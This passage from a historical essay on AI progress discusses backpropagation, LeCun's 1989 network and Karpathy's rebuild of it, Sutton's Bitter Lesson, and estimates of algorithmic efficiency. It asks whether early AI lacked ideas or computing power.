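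Minsky and Papert's theorems about simple perceptrons were correct, but they were wrong to forecast that adding layers would achieve little. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they gave their "intuitive judgment" that this extension would be sterile, though they called the question an important one for research. In a 1971 report to their sponsors, they wrote that they believed a machine with an extra layer could do little more than a simple perceptron. In a new edition of the book in 1988, after the revival of neural networks, they wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969 and argued that large networks trained by gradual adjustment would fail to scale up. Practitioners could evidently be too pessimistic about an approach they did not favour while being too optimistic about their own.

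### Backpropagation and the wait for machines

Early researchers lacked a practical way to train a network's inner layers. If a network has 10,000 weights and gets an answer wrong, one could change each weight slightly, run the network again and see whether the answer improves, but that takes 10,000 runs for a single round of corrections. Back-propagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards, calculating each unit's contribution to the error from the contributions of the units it feeds. This shows which way to adjust all 10,000 weights and takes only as much computation as a few runs. It requires units whose output rises smoothly, because a small change to a weight usually has no effect on the output of a unit that is only on or off.

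Back-propagation was a conceptual breakthrough by any reasonable definition, which supports McCarthy's view that something was missing. Paul Werbos had proposed using the method for neural networks before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986. Chauvet quotes the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who wrote in 1988 that the revived neural-network approach had grown in about five years from "an obscure cult claiming a few true believers" into a vigorous movement.

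In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used back-propagation to train a network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had just under 10,000 adjustable weights and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network then misread 5 percent of the digits in a test. Descendants of the network were soon reading cheques, but neural networks did not become the dominant approach in the field.

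In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Their network's first five guesses missed the right object in 15.3 percent of cases, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The network was similar in design to LeCun's but much larger, and it used the same training method. It had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs.

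Training the 2012 network took roughly seven million times as much computation as training LeCun's. LeCun's network needed about 65,000 multiplications to read one image and went through its 7,291 images 23 times. The 2012 network needed about 700 million multiplications per image and went through its 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. The 1989 workstation would have needed more than 50,000 years to train the 2012 network. The photographs also came from the internet, which hardly anyone used in 1989.

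So from 1986 onwards, researchers mostly lacked machines and data. Krizhevsky and colleagues contributed new techniques, such as switching off random units during training so that the network could not rely too heavily on any one. They also wrote efficient programs for graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games. These contributions mattered, but they were small compared with the central idea, which was by then at least 25 years old.

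### LeCun's network, 33 years later

In March 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network to find out how much later ideas could have improved it. He described the results in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. The original images were no longer available, so he shrank similar digits from a newer collection and used those instead. Training had taken three days in 1989, and his laptop did it in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast.

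Karpathy then changed the training methods while keeping the network about the same size. He used a better measure of error and a better rule for adjusting weights, replaced the units with a simpler kind, shifted the images slightly at random to add variety, and switched off random units during training. Separately, he trained the network on about seven times as many images.

| | Errors with 7,291 training images | Errors with 50,000 training images |
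|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| 2022 methods | 1.6% | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60 percent of the errors, and more data alone removed about a third. If the two effects had been independent, they would have cut the error rate to about 1.1 percent. The actual figure was slightly higher, because some of the methods make up for a lack of data and help less when there is plenty. Ideas and resources therefore partly substituted for each other, unlike in the satisfiability test.

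The experiment suggests that new ideas helped more than extra data on this small task, but it does not reproduce the conditions of 1989. The new methods needed about 80 passes through the images instead of 23, which would have taken more than ten days on the original workstation. Karpathy also chose methods that 33 years of experiments by others had shown to work. Most importantly, both versions only read digits. With seven million times the computing, the same basic design learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object. A network of 10,000 weights could not have learned to do that, however much training methods improved.

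### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on learning by trial and error, argued from cases like these in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), that over seventy years of AI, general methods that use growing computing power had ultimately won by a large margin. Researchers, he wrote, kept building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This was satisfying and always helped in the short run, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough eventually came from relying on more computing power instead. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. He thought search and learning were the two methods that seemed to improve without limit as computing power grew.

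Sutton's argument fits Cyc and the expert systems well, and it explains why so many researchers were disappointed by how Deep Blue won. It fits the chess experiments less well. Stockfish improved greatly even at a fixed hardware speed, and until 2020 its developers achieved this with human-designed rules for judging positions. But they used millions of test games to decide which rules to keep, so a defender of Sutton could argue that computing deserves half the credit.

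Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture, so the networks did not have to learn this from examples. People also chose each network's overall design and collected and labelled the training data. In Brooks's view, human ingenuity had moved to another part of the problem.

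The transformer, the network design behind large language models, is a good test of the disagreement. Earlier language networks usually processed a text one word at a time and carried forward a summary of the earlier words. A transformer compares all the words with one another directly, and during training it can process them all at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The design, which Google researchers published in 2017, was a new idea about how to represent text and learn from it. But it contains almost nothing specific to English or any other language, and it succeeded because it made better use of large machines.

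The transformer therefore supports both sides. Sutton's claim is about which ideas last. He never claimed that computing works without methods, and search and learning are themselves ideas. His claim would have been hard advice to follow in 1970, however. A researcher who gave up hand-written knowledge that year to work only on learning would have waited about forty years for machines fast enough to make that choice worthwhile, with few results to show a sponsor in the meantime.

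### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers now try to measure how much language models gain from better methods. They usually compare how much computing a new method and an old one need to train equally good models. If the new method needs a third as much, they count it as a threefold improvement in efficiency.

No single test can compare old AI models with new ones, because it is either too hard for the old models or too easy for the new ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. They gave each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, set so that a model should score 50 percent when the two are equal. With estimates of the computing used for each model, they then compared models of equal capability. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, which has the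 same title, the training computing needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year. By comparison, hardware that doubles in speed every two years becomes only 1.4 times as fast each year.

Other estimates vary widely. An earlier study found that efficiency improved about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, or 22,000-fold in total. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated an improvement of 16 to 60 times a year. It measures how much less computing later developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depended heavily on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used huge amounts of computing to compensate for inefficient methods. According to the commenter, this made later models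 look very efficient by comparison.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked which ideas had produced the factor of 22,000. They trained small networks with individual improvements removed, and measured how much more computing each network then needed. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Their separate effects multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but using all of them together reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9.

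Gundlach and colleagues propose that the most important ideas help more on larger machines. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, a 1997 network design that was standard before it. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing to reach a modest level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of computing for training a notable model in 2023, gives a factor of several hundred. Most of the remaining gain in efficiency came from correcting an earlier rule about how to divide computing between a bigger network and more text.

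In total, the researchers could account for a factor of 3,360, and 88 percent of that (on a logarithmic scale) came from the two improvements that grow with scale. The figure is uncertain because they had to extrapolate a long way from networks with at most 29 million weights. But it means that a rate of progress depends on the design used for comparison. If developers train the same transformer design with more computing every year, without any new ideas, their methods seem to improve by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

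### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published unusually detailed information on the same question in December 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that recent gains in capability had depended more on better algorithms than on more computing. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some of the most capable in the world, had used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, less than outsiders had assumed.

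Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, gave evidence for the same conclusion in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compared how well models predict text after the first stage of training with how capable they are at the end of training. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general index of capability. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149.

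The first stage of training therefore cannot explain these gains. But the second stage also uses computing, sometimes a great deal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of new ideas. Learning by trial and error is also not new, since Samuel's checkers program improved by playing against itself in the 1950s. The method became useful for general tasks only once developers could start from a model that had already learned much from text. McCandlish himself said that computing remains an important foundation for AI research, and developers need it to discover which methods work.

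### What this means for 1970

None of these measurements covers the period of the early forecasts. They compare one neural network with another when both can already do the task to some extent. No such ratio exists for the symbolic programs of 1970, because relative efficiency cannot be measured when one method cannot reach the result at all. More speed would not have enabled SHRDLU to discuss politics, because nobody had written any rules for it to use.

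The measurements suggest that thinking of the transformer in 1970 would not have been enough to build a language model. A laboratory's computer running at a million operations a second would have needed 32 years for the smallest comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, which took about 10^15 operations. A model trained with the typical amount of computation for 2023 would have taken about 400 million years, and the largest models of that year far longer. Even if a laboratory had finished the small comparison, it would have found a modest gain, with little sign of how useful the method would later become. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that researchers today may likewise overlook an important idea until they can test it on a large machine.

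This suggests that the missing ideas and the slow machines were related causes. Researchers can think of a method without a fast computer, as Linnainmaa did, but they usually need one to find out whether it is worth pursuing. Tasks like chess are the exception, because researchers can see that a method is better after a few games on a small machine. That may be one reason chess programmers recognised the value of alpha-beta pruning much sooner than the rest of the field recognised the value of back-propagation.

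A better experiment would extend Christiano's two matches to several tasks, such as chess, reading print, translation and planning. For each task, researchers would test every combination of methods, computing power and amount of data from 1970 and today, eight in all. If modern methods did well with the computing power and data of 1970, the field had lacked ideas. If old methods did well with modern computing power and data, it had lacked resources. If only the fully modern combination did well, it had lacked both. The computing allowed in each test would have to include whatever was used to develop and tune the method, because modern methods would otherwise benefit from fifty years of experiments that weren't counted.

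Most of this can be tested now, since a phone can emulate a computer from 1970. But nobody can directly test whether the researchers of 1970 would have found the later ideas themselves if they had had fast machines. The nearest substitute might be to train a language model only on text written before 1970, then give it a modern computer and a few million labelled images to experiment with. It would have less training text than today's models, and its makers would have to keep all later knowledge out of its training. But if it arrived at something like back-propagation after enough failed experiments, that would be good evidence that faster machines would have led researchers to the missing ideas.
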